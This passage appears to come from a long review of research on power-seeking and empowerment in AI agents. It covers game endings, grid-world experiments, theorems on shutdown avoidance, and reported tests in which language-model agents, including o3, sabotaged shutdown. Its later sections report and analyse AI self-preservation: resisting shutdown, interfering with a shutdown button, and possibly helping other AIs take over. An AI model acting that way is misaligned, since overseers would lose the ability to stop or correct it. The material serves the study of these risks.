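They found that when each player has one animal and the two are equally strong, neither player can draw. For animals that can't leap over water, the winner depends largely on whether the distance between them is odd or even. Every step changes this distance by exactly one, so it is always odd on one player's turns and always even on the other's. Animals must be one step apart for a capture, so only the player who moves when the distance is odd can capture. In one position, White is to move and could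 reach Black's den first, but the route between the two rivers would let Black capture White's animal, and Black wins in six moves.

Van Rijn and Vis then looked for short sequences of tests that would determine the result without the full database. They correctly classified every ending with two animals using nine features, including parity, the distance between the animals and which player can reach the enemy den first. The number of legal moves wasn't one of the nine, so a player doesn't need it to know the result, but van Rijn and Vis didn't check whether it correlates with winning.

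Lions and tigers can leap across the rivers. A leap along the length of a river covers four squares, so it doesn't change whether a distance is odd or even, and it therefore reverses which player can capture. In one ending between two tigers, White would lose if neither tiger could leap, but with leaps White can win in ten moves. White wins because a leap is available at the right moment, but a count of legal moves would give that leap no more weight than a step in the wrong direction.

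## Simulated agents that seek empowerment

Players of a solved game value options only as a means to winning, but researchers have built simulated agents whose only goal is to have options. They usually measure options by empowerment, which is how much information an agent's next n actions can carry about the state that follows. In the usual design, the program computes the empowerment of every state the agent could move to next, then moves the agent to the state where it is highest. If such an agent does well at a task that nobody gave it, keeping options open is a good heuristic for that task.

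### Boxes, poles and ghosts

*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2014) summarises early experiments with empowerment in mazes, box pushing and pole balancing. In mazes, empowerment correlated strongly with closeness centrality, which is high for places that are only a few steps from everywhere else. In pole balancing, the perfectly upright position was among the most empowered states.

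An agent that seeks empowerment is drawn to a box if it can push it. Suppose an agent can step in four directions or stand still, and looks two steps ahead. On an open floor it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Next to a box too heavy to move, it can reach only 11 cells, which gives 3.46 bits. If it can push the box, it can produce 16 different arrangements of itself and the box, which gives 4 bits. But if the box's position doesn't count as part of the state, its empowerment next to the pushable box is 3.70 bits, the same as on an open floor.

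Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, found a similar effect with a simulated walking robot, called an ant, in a closed arena with a ball. When only the ball's position counted toward empowerment, the ant learned to walk to the ball. When all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball counted, it walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there.

An upright pole offers a lot of empowerment because small pushes have large effects on it. Half a second after the same gentle push, a one-metre pendulum that started upright has moved about 2.3 times as far as one that started hanging down. When there is some noise, larger movements are easier to tell apart, so the agent can choose between more distinguishable futures. In a reference calculation by Ji and colleagues, a pendulum has the most empowerment when it points straight up, and a ball in a walled box has the most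 at the centre. They also tried two older methods that learn empowerment from experience, one of which found both of these places while the other found neither.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) simulated a pole hinged to a moving cart. The agent could push the cart gently or hard in either direction, or leave it alone. A run ended when the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. An agent that maximised three-step empowerment kept the pole near upright, and its movements resembled those of an agent rewarded for every step it survived. The two objectives coincide partly because a run that has ended has only one possible future, and therefore no empowerment, and partly because the upright position is both the furthest from falling and the most sensitive to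 pushes.

Seeking empowerment would conflict with a different task, such as letting a pendulum hang still, because the agent would swing the pendulum upright instead. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, found that empowerment agents prefer unstable fixed points, which are positions that a system keeps only until something disturbs it.

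Anthony and colleagues applied empowerment to two games, one based on Sokoban and the other on Pac-Man. They limited how many action sequences the agent could keep in mind, as a stand-in for limited memory. They gave it a "soft horizon", so that it favoured sequences likely to leave it with high empowerment later, and they grouped sequences with overlapping sets of possible futures into strategies. They report that the agent chose intuitively sensible actions, although it had no stated goal in either game. Their paper discusses the sense of beauty often believed to guide chess masters, but only as a motivating example.

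In Sokoban, a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. One example is a room of four by four squares, empty except for one box, with an agent that looks far enough ahead to count every arrangement it could ever reach.

| Where the box is | Squares the box can still occupy | Arrangements of box and worker | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 16 | 240 | 7.9 bits |
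| Against a wall | 4 | 60 | 5.9 bits |
| In a corner | 1 | 15 | 3.9 bits |

The agent therefore avoids pushing boxes into corners, which is good play in most puzzles because the box can never come out. But if the marked square is in a corner, solving the puzzle lowers the agent's empowerment by four bits, so the agent never solves it.

In the Pac-Man game, too, seeking empowerment only partly matches good play. A captured player has no options left, so an empowerment agent has a reason to flee, as any good player does. Ordinary Pac-Man also awards points for eating dots, and an eaten dot doesn't come back. If the dots count as part of the state, eating one gives up the choice of whether to eat it later.

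*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) added the Gambler's Problem, in which a player decides how much to stake on each of a series of coin flips. Anthony writes that the agent's performance mattered less than working within limits like those of living things. These experiments are therefore better evidence that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour without instructions than that this behaviour is close to optimal.

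### A dead end that holds the reward

Moving the reward is enough to make the empowerment-maximizing policy differ from the optimal one. Suppose a corridor one cell wide and three cells long opens into a large room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the closed end. The agent again has five actions and looks two steps ahead.

| Position | Cells within two steps | Empowerment | Reward per step |
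|---|---|---|---|
| Closed end of the corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 |
| One step out | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0 |
| Two steps out | 7 | 2.81 bits | 0 |
| Edge of the room | 11 | 3.46 bits | 0 |
| One step into the room | 13 | 3.70 bits | 0 |

Every step away from the reward raises the agent's empowerment, so an agent that starts at the closed end walks out and doesn't return. With a discount rate of 0.9, it collects a total reward of 1, while an agent that stays put collects 10. Putting the reward in the room wouldn't reliably help, because many cells there have an empowerment of 3.70 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer the one with the reward.

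*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) reports the same kind of conflict in a grid world with a goal in the lower left. When only empowerment counted, the most valuable cells were in the upper right, where the agent could reach many others, and cells near corners and dead ends had low values. The method has separate weights for reward and empowerment, which a designer can set.

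Empowerment may be more useful as an aid to exploration than as a goal. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimated empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour and used it to guide agents that had to reach specified goals. They reasoned that places with more possible futures deserve more exploration. For example, picking up a key gives access to a new room. They found that this improved exploration in tasks where rewards were rare. They also observe that an agent stuck in a dead end has very low empowerment, so using empowerment as a guide could steer exploration away from a goal that lies there.

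### Looking too far ahead or not far enough

An agent's horizon n, the number of steps over which it counts its options, can change what it does. In a room of five by five cells, an agent with a two-step horizon has the most empowerment at the centre, where it can reach 13 cells. It could reach no more than 13 in a much larger hall next door, so it has no reason to go there. If the way to the hall is a long corridor, the agent has a reason to stay in the room, because it can reach only five cells in two steps from inside the corridor.

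With a horizon of eight steps, the agent can reach all 25 cells from anywhere in the closed room. Its empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere, so it has no preference about where to stand. A longer horizon makes a distant hall attractive if the agent can get there, but can also make every place in a small world equally attractive.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested an agent with a five-step horizon on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored 15, up to a maximum of 30. In one version, a full food source had a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The agent had to stand on a source to see whether it had food.

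The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the area around it. The other source was eight steps away, beyond its horizon. A ten-step horizon would have reached it, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't try one, which would have raised the number of action sequences from 3,125 to almost 9.8 million. The agent may therefore have stayed near one source as much because of limited computation as because it sought empowerment.

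Noise lowers empowerment because it weakens the connection between what an agent does and what happens. Suppose one machine lets the agent choose reliably between a prize of 1 and nothing. Another offers a choice between 10 and nothing, but one time in ten it delivers the opposite of what the agent chose. The reliable machine gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, and the unreliable one 0.53 bits. An agent maximizing its average prize should use the unreliable machine, which yields 9 on average, but an agent maximizing empowerment would use the reliable one, because mutual information measures how well the agent controls which outcome occurs, regardless of how much the outcomes matter.

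### Having options and using them

An empowerment agent, like the hiker at the peak, has no reason to leave the best place it finds. The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed, instead rewards agents for using their options. The reward at each step is larger when the agent's choice of action is less predictable. Choosing among nine moves with equal probability gives a reward of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, while always making the same move gives none. The agent maximises the discounted total of these rewards, so it also seeks places where it will have many moves later. It avoids death because a dead agent has only one available move.

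They compared the two principles in a grid world where agents needed food to keep moving. An agent with a five-step empowerment horizon went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The occupancy agent roamed much more widely. In a four-room version, it visited every room but went straight to the food when its energy was low. With the pole and cart, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side and used much more of the track than the empowerment agent did.

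Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found a similar contrast on their grid. Their occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, while their empowerment agent stayed near one. Staying near one source is a poor way to explore the grid, but it can help an agent survive. They also tested an agent that acted to avoid running out of energy and to reduce its uncertainty. When they made it cautious, it too settled beside one source, and it lived longer and explored less as they increased its caution.

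The two principles can also lead to different behaviour around noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a version of the occupancy agent that was rewarded for unpredictable results as well as unpredictable actions. They added a room where every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The more weight they gave to unpredictable results, the more the room attracted the agent, although far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. They didn't test an empowerment agent in this room, but well inside it all actions have the same range of results, so one-step empowerment is zero and an empowerment agent would have a reason to leave. Predicting only that both agents would "keep their options open" is therefore not enough to tell which of them would enter the room.

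Both kinds of agent avoid death because the programmer has represented it as a single state with only one available action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that occupancy agents' apparently goal-directed behaviour comes from a survival constraint implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. If death instead led to thousands of states that an agent could choose between, the same objective could favour dying.

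### Learning to build without a reward

In large environments, a program can't list every action sequence. Craftax-Classic, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft, offers 17 actions at each step and describes the agent's surroundings with 1,345 numbers. Ji and colleagues therefore trained two policies together. The first learns many skills, which are ways of behaving that lead to different results, and a classifier predicts from those results which skill the agent is using. The better the classifier predicts the skill from a given starting point, the more distinct futures the agent can choose from there. The classifier's performance is converted into a score that, under ideal conditions, is a lower bound on empowerment. The second policy receives that score as its only reward and learns to reach places where the score is high.

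In each test, the second policy controlled the agent for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill took over for up to 900 more. Without any reward from the game, the agents consistently earned seven or eight of its 22 achievements. The best previous result for agents that explored without rewards was about 5.5 achievements after the same amount of training. In one run, the agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword during the first phase. Different skills continued from that point and, between them, made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy.

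Early in training, agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, forming a kind of house, while defending themselves against enemies. An agent rewarded only for surviving learned to survive but not to craft. Tools and materials are useful for many achievements, so collecting them raises both empowerment and the game's score. These results are the best evidence so far that seeking empowerment can produce complicated, useful behaviour in a large environment.

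The achievement count includes the second phase, in which the agent uses its options and no longer tries to increase them, so the policy that seeks empowerment should not be credited with all seven or eight achievements. The agent also leaves more than half of the list undone.

Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over 12 features of the agent's inventory, leaving out health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise, an agent could have gained empowerment from being able to control its exact health, including by lowering it. Choosing the inventory builds in some knowledge of what is useful in the game, even though the agent receives no reward for it.

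The estimate can also rise without the agent gaining any useful control. In one version of the ant experiment, the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, so the empowerment estimate went up even though the ant hardly moved. Nor does a higher game score always indicate more empowerment. In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues removed a term that makes the skill score a valid estimate of empowerment, and the resulting agents earned more than nine achievements, the highest count of any version.

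### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues define by averaging over possible goals, avoids some of empowerment's problems. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, they criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary horizon unrelated to the agent's discount rate. They give an example in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the horizon grows.

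Suppose an agent moves forever between a hub and three rooms, choosing a room on one step and returning to the hub on the next. Its empowerment at the hub is 1.58 bits over an odd number of steps, because it can end in any of the three rooms, and zero over an even number, because it always ends at the hub. POWER doesn't alternate in this way. With independent uniform rewards, the agent spends half its time in the room with the highest reward, which averages 3/4, and half in the hub, whose reward averages 1/2. The hub's POWER therefore approaches 5/8 as γ approaches 1.

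A small version of the two environments with black and red states, which come from the same appendix, shows how far the measures can differ. The agent passes through one of two black states, then reaches one of two red states and stays there. In one environment, each black state leads to a different red state. In the other, the agent can go from either black state to either red one. Its empowerment at the start is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon, because at each step it can be in either of two states. With γ at 0.5, its POWER is 0.62 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second, where it can choose the better state of each colour. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could be adjusted for such cases, perhaps by measuring the agent's control over its whole path.

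An agent that sought POWER for its own sake would also fail in the dead-end example. For the usual symmetrical distributions of rewards, the closed end of the corridor has less POWER than the open floor, so the agent would leave it.

### The most powerful places in a maze

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER in several grid worlds by drawing many random reward functions and solving for the best policy under each. Each cell's reward came independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners.

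Part of that result follows from counting the cells the agent can occupy next. If it can also stand still, it has three from a corner, four from the middle of a side and five from the centre. The best of k uniform rewards averages k/(k + 1), so for an extremely short-sighted agent these positions have a POWER of 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. An extremely far-sighted agent can settle in the best of all nine cells wherever it starts, so every position has a POWER close to 9/10.

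In a maze, Harris found that a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least in dead ends. Its POWER was about the same at every junction. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER at the few places near the centre of the maze. For example, it had more at a central junction, which was at most seven steps from any cell, than at an outlying junction ten steps from the far corner. Harris found the same pattern in a less regular grid of 220 cells.

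Harris describes POWER as concentrating in fewer places as agents become more far-sighted. This is true of how places rank by POWER, but the differences between them can become very small. Harris's animation of the maze rescales its colours for each discount rate, so a small difference can look as striking as a large one. At γ = 0.99, Turner and colleagues' bound limits the difference in POWER between neighbouring cells to 0.01, so two cells ten steps apart differ by at most 0.1.

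These maps also don't show where an agent with a particular goal will go. It may pass through the centre, or it may start next to its goal and never go near the centre. In reply to a reader, Harris proposed recording an agent's POWER along its route, and expected it to rise as the agent approached a junction and fall as it committed to a destination. That experiment would test the prediction about behaviour more directly than a map of the cells with the most POWER.

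### What one agent's choices do to another

Harris also simulated two agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI system. When their goals were unrelated, places that were valuable to one tended to be bad for the other, and the agents usually competed even though neither had any goal of harming the other.

For example, suppose a person can settle in any of three places, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The person picks the best one and gets 3/4 on average. Now suppose an AI system chooses first, and two agents can't share a place.

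| What the AI system does | Person's average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the place it likes best, and its tastes are unrelated to the person's | 2/3 |
| Takes the place it likes best, and its tastes are the same as the person's | 1/2 |
| Leaves the person's favourite place free | 3/4 |

An AI system with unrelated tastes lowers the person's average because it occupies a place the person might have wanted. One with the same tastes lowers it more, because it always takes the place the person wanted most. An AI system that cares about where the person ends up helps the person. If the agents could share places, the person's average would be 3/4 in every case.

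Harris found a more complicated conflict in a grid with a dead-end corridor. When both agents were far-sighted enough, the AI agent could benefit from being able to trap the other agent in the corridor. But trapping it meant standing at the entrance, which reduced the AI agent's own options. In the case Harris describes, the AI agent valued keeping its own options more than trapping the other agent, although it still placed some value on having the option to trap it.

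Agents that maximise their own empowerment don't always compete either. Salge and colleagues report that whether they do depends heavily on the situation. In some situations one agent can gain only at the other's expense, while in others both end up with high empowerment even though each considers only its own.

Agents can also affect one another by changing their surroundings. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes agents that rebuild a world of blocks to increase their own empowerment. Some could climb, some could fly and some could do neither. The experimenters also calculated the empowerment that a different kind of agent would have in the same place in a rebuilt world. It was usually lower than the builder's. The climbing agent sometimes produced a world that also suited the flying agent, but only by accident. The agent that could neither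 climb nor fly built a world that gave the other two more empowerment than it gave the builder, but less than they had in the worlds they built for themselves.

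## Extending the theorems to trained agents

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems cover agents that act optimally for a reward function, and count every rearrangement of that function equally. Neither condition describes a typical modern AI system, which developers train by repeatedly adjusting a neural network's weights. In later papers, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal play, and Krakovna and Kramar consider only the goals that fit an agent's training.

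### Decision rules that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider any rule that takes a parameter and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The parameter can be a utility function or something as simple as a number from 1 to 6. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

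Sometimes n different rearrangements each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B. If they all produce permitted settings, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, even from different starting settings, then every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

In the paper's example, Pac-Man can end the game by dying to a ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple, and these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the best ending dies in two of the six possible orders, those where death has utility 10. Swapping that 10 with either fruit's utility turns these two orders into the other four, in which the agent reaches a fruit, just as swaps led away from the dead end at the junction.

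This count doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. The table applies six rules to the same six settings. Under the third rule, the agent chooses each ending with probability proportional to e^(u/5), where u is the ending's utility.

| Rule | Chance of ghost if its utility is 10 | If 5 | If 0 | Settings favouring ghost | Settings favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
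| Pick the worst ending | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| Usually pick better endings | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| Pick at random from endings worth at least 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Pick any ending at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 6 |
| Always pick the ghost | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 | 0 |

The first five rules treat the endings alike apart from their utilities, so each picks the ghost a third of the time on average. A rule that always picks the worst ending avoids the ghost as often as one that always picks the best. The tendency therefore comes from symmetry and requires no competence. Turner and Tadepalli call the last rule "stubborn", and it isn't retargetable because no change to the utilities affects what it does. They prove in an appendix that every rule depending only on the expected utilities of outcomes is retargetable.

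The theorem thus covers many more kinds of agent than the 2021 results did, but its result is still a count of settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "tends to" still refers to a range of rearranged objectives, not to any particular agent.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. Here the parameter is the reward function developers use, and the outcome is what the trained agent does. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

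The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If each first action has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, an action other than down is best in four fifths of the rearrangements of the rewards, ignoring ties. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same four-to-one ratio for a simple learner that tries the actions many times and settles on the one that seems best.

Suppose the player will die unless it goes down a ladder. By the same counting method, an agent that cares only about its first action will still usually choose something other than down, and die. An agent that cares about where it ends up will usually go down, because staying alive allows many more endings. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if they can be redirected only between actions.

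They then ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room. If each possible screen after 1,000 steps has its own reward, most ways of rearranging those rewards among the screens favour leaving, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. But a more realistic reward would depend on what the player is carrying, with a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet.

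Suppose a learner can explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword or both items. If a key is worth 5 and a sword 2, a learner that manages to get only one item will stay for the key. If the values are swapped, it will leave for the sword. A learner that can get both will leave either way, because together they are worth 7.

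Counting screens gives leaving an enormous advantage, but each side has only two possible inventories. For the inventory version, Turner and Tadepalli show only that at least as many settings favour leaving as staying. The strength of the prediction depends on which differences affect the reward, much as the odds in the fork depended on whether the agent cared about wallpaper.

How easily an agent can be redirected also depends on the learning algorithm. DQN, from 2015, never got out of the first room, so changing the items' values couldn't make it leave. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores much more widely and is probably easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that agents in 2022 weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They base this on the known abilities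 of the two algorithms and didn't train agents on rearranged rewards to check.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one the developers used in training. A goal is training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in its training states is optimal for that goal. They also assume that training is equally likely to select any of the training-compatible goals.

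One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

The theorem concerns an agent that enters an unfamiliar state where it can shut itself down. Shutting down gives a reward once, whereas the agent can collect rewards repeatedly in any state it can keep returning to. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent could instead step into a room and stay there. Staying there is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the room's reward. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be at least ten times the room's, for example 8 against 0.5. If the two rewards are swapped, staying in the room is worth 80 and shutting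 down is worth 0.5. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped rewards fit the training as well as the original ones.

If there are n such rooms, n swaps lead away from shutdown, so at least n of every n + 1 training-compatible goals favour avoiding it, leaving aside ties. A room qualifies if the total weight on its reward, after discounting, is greater than 1, so n is larger for more patient agents. Suppose the agent can stop anywhere in a long corridor of rooms. With γ at 0.9, the first 22 rooms qualify, and at least 22 of every 23 goals (about 96%) favour avoiding shutdown. With γ at 0.99, the first 459 rooms qualify, and the minimum rises to 459 of every 460 goals (about 99.8%).

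Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, including a finite number of states and a high γ. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training, so rearranging rewards among the states it can reach from the new one can't affect how it behaved in training.

The assumption that no reward is negative also matters. With one room, γ at 0.9 and rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only 5% of the time. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, shutting down is optimal 95% of the time, because it stops the negative rewards. Programmers often give an agent a small negative reward at each step to make it finish quickly.

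Krakovna and Kramar call power-seeking incentives "probable" if they are likely to arise in trained agents, and "predictive" if they let an observer foresee undesirable behaviour in new situations. Their theorem gives a prediction about any agent whose goal is selected at random in the way they describe. Whether the incentives are probable depends on whether real training resembles that selection, a question they leave to future work. *The Veto Variable* describes their approach as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility.

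Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the equal probabilities are implausible because they imply that training teaches an agent nothing about states it hasn't visited. People who come across an unattended albino snake have probably never had to decide whether to steal one, but they can apply what they have learned about stealing. Modern networks also learn general features of situations, so Thorstad expects that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake wouldn't steal an albino one either.

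CoinRun partly supports this objection. If an agent's goal in an unfamiliar level were equally likely to be any of 100 places, the agent would run to the end 1% of the time. In fact, the agent's training carried over to the new level, although it hadn't learned what the designers wanted. Krakovna and Kramar only need to predict that an agent won't shut down, not where it will go. But if general lessons carry over, willingness to shut down could too. Thorstad accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests and thinks that adding more could make systems safer.

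### What reward does in training

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. A year later, Turner added a note to the top of the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Turner now thought the post gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

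In a common family of training methods called policy gradients, a network tries actions and receives rewards. In the simplest version, each update changes its weights in proportion to

reward × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. The gradient is the direction of change that most increases the logarithm of that probability. A positive reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. For example, rewarding a robot for loading cups into a dishwasher may strengthen its ability to recognise cups and its tendency to pick them up. It need not make the robot want rewards, or even represent them.

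This undermines counting reward functions, because a reward that the agent never receives can't affect its training. Suppose there are 100 possible final states and the agent reaches only four of them during training. With independent rewards, a far-sighted optimal agent would go to one of the other 96 for 96% of reward functions. But rearranging the rewards of those 96 states wouldn't change the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about learners that never leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a note on the blog post, Turner says that their paper treats reward functions more realistically.

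Behaviour at the optimum may still be worth understanding. If a reward function would make a perfect agent dangerous, developers need some reason to expect that a very good agent would be safe. An agent also doesn't have to find the best policy to notice that shutting down is worse than some obvious alternative. Turner once defended the theorems this way but later withdrew the defence. The main difficulty is that a perfect policy for anything as complicated as the real world would require impossible amounts of computation, so we may learn as little about real systems from studying it as we learn about a grandmaster's thinking from an endgame tablebase.

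*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a kind of search for a policy that maximises expected reward. This is compatible with Turner's account of individual updates, because a search can favour policies that earn high reward in training without determining which of them it finds or what that policy will do elsewhere. The two CoinRun goals, for example, would have earned the same reward in training.

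A contributor to an online discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that Turner's account fails even for policy gradients because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can itself learn during a task. For example, suppose a different colour of door earns a reward in every game, and the network can see its rewards. A good policy would be to try some doors and then keep using the colour that worked. Such a network uses reward to guide its choices, though it may not pursue reward outside these games.

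*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts power-seeking without assuming that all goals are equally likely. A system with an ambitious goal that its developers didn't intend might behave well whenever it expected them to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal. This could make goals that favour power more common than they would be if all goals were equally likely. But the system would already need to have such a goal and understand enough about its supervisors to act on it.

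### What a prediction would need

Training may make some goals far more likely than others, and the counting argument can allow for this. Suppose that n swaps lead away from shutdown, as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, and that each goal favouring shutdown is at most k times as likely as any of the goals its swaps produce. Ignoring ties, the agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

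n / (n + k).

With 22 swaps, this is 96% if k is 1, 50% if k is 22, and 10% if k is 198. So to predict what a trained system will do, we need to know roughly how large k is, and we can't learn that from the theorem. We can't learn it from Tarsney's theorems either, because they cover only processes that make a goal and its rearrangements equally likely.

Goals about general features of a situation could make k very large. A system whose goal is to do what its user asks values shutting down highly when the user asks it to. Swapping the values of shutdown and one other state turns this goal into "do what the user asks, except here". Training that often rewards obedience might rarely produce this exception. But if the system never received a shutdown request in training, it might just as easily have learned to finish its task whatever happens, which would fit its training equally well.

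Predicting power-seeking also requires evidence about how far into the future the agent's learned goal extends. Suppose an agent can either get a reward of 1 per step, or spend ten steps gathering resources and then get 2 per step. Gathering resources gives more total reward only if the agent cares about more than the next 20 steps. The discount rate that developers use in training doesn't tell us whether it does, because the learned goal may have a different horizon. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AI systems that want things like high reward, and treats short-term and long-term versions separately. It speculates that a system concerned with distant rewards might help other AI systems take over because it expected them to reward it afterwards.

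Researchers who know an agent's preferences can predict what it will do without counting goals. Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can change how likely someone is to press its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

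Suppose an agent values running at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, which gives the agent an expected value of 7. Interfering with the button reduces that chance to 10% and raises the expected value to 9.4, so the agent interferes.

Thorstad replies that the agent may change its mind when people ask it to shut down, because the request is evidence that continuing to run could be very harmful. If the request lowers the value of running from 10 to 2, interfering is worth 2.2 and leaving the button alone is worth 3. An agent that can raise the chance of a press to 90% would do so, since that is worth 3.8. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to interfering after a request. Both replies assume that the agent cares about what people want, or at least about the harm they warn of. For a system that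 cares only about paperclips, a request to stop may only indicate that someone is about to press the button.

Developers may also be able to train agents whose choice between running and stopping doesn't depend on their other goals. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins while remaining neutral about how long they ran. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two possible lengths, choosing each half the time scores 1 bit, and choosing one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits. The trained agents scored close to the best possible on both neutrality and collecting coins in runs of a given length.

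Thorstad objects that neutrality about run length could make agents much less useful. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, a perfectly neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always picks the long run and gets 100. But no change in the value of the coins would make the neutral agent more likely to choose the long run. Its choice of length, like the stubborn rule in Pac-Man, cannot be retargeted, so the theorem about retargetable agents gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid stopping early.

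## What trained AI systems have done in tests

An agent that blocks its own shutdown halfway through a job has kept its options open, but it may only have been trying to finish the job. Most recent experiments on this use language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it run commands or edit files.

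In tests, several trained AI agents have ignored or obstructed orders to stop. The British government's AI Security Institute warns that worrying behaviour often has a benign explanation, such as conflicting instructions. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because a confused model can take the same action.

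### What would tell the explanations apart

An agent that resists shutdown may be pursuing its assigned task and treating shutdown as an obstacle. It may be unsure whether its instructions require it to finish the task or to stop. Or it may have a general tendency to stay on and gain resources, whatever its task. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Situation | Task pursuit | Unclear instructions | General pull |
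|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | Resists | Sometimes resists | Resists |
| The same, but the instructions clearly put shutdown first | May resist | Complies | May resist |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| The agent can freely take a permission it doesn't need | No reason to take it | May take it by mistake | Takes it |

An agent may keep its options open because doing so helps with its task, or because it has a general tendency to do so. To tell which, researchers need a test in which the best action for the task is not the one that keeps options open. Even then, an agent that complies might have a weak tendency to keep options open and a stronger tendency to obey.

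### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such experiments, notes that models sometimes sabotaged shutdown even when explicitly told not to. But Thorstad suggests most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

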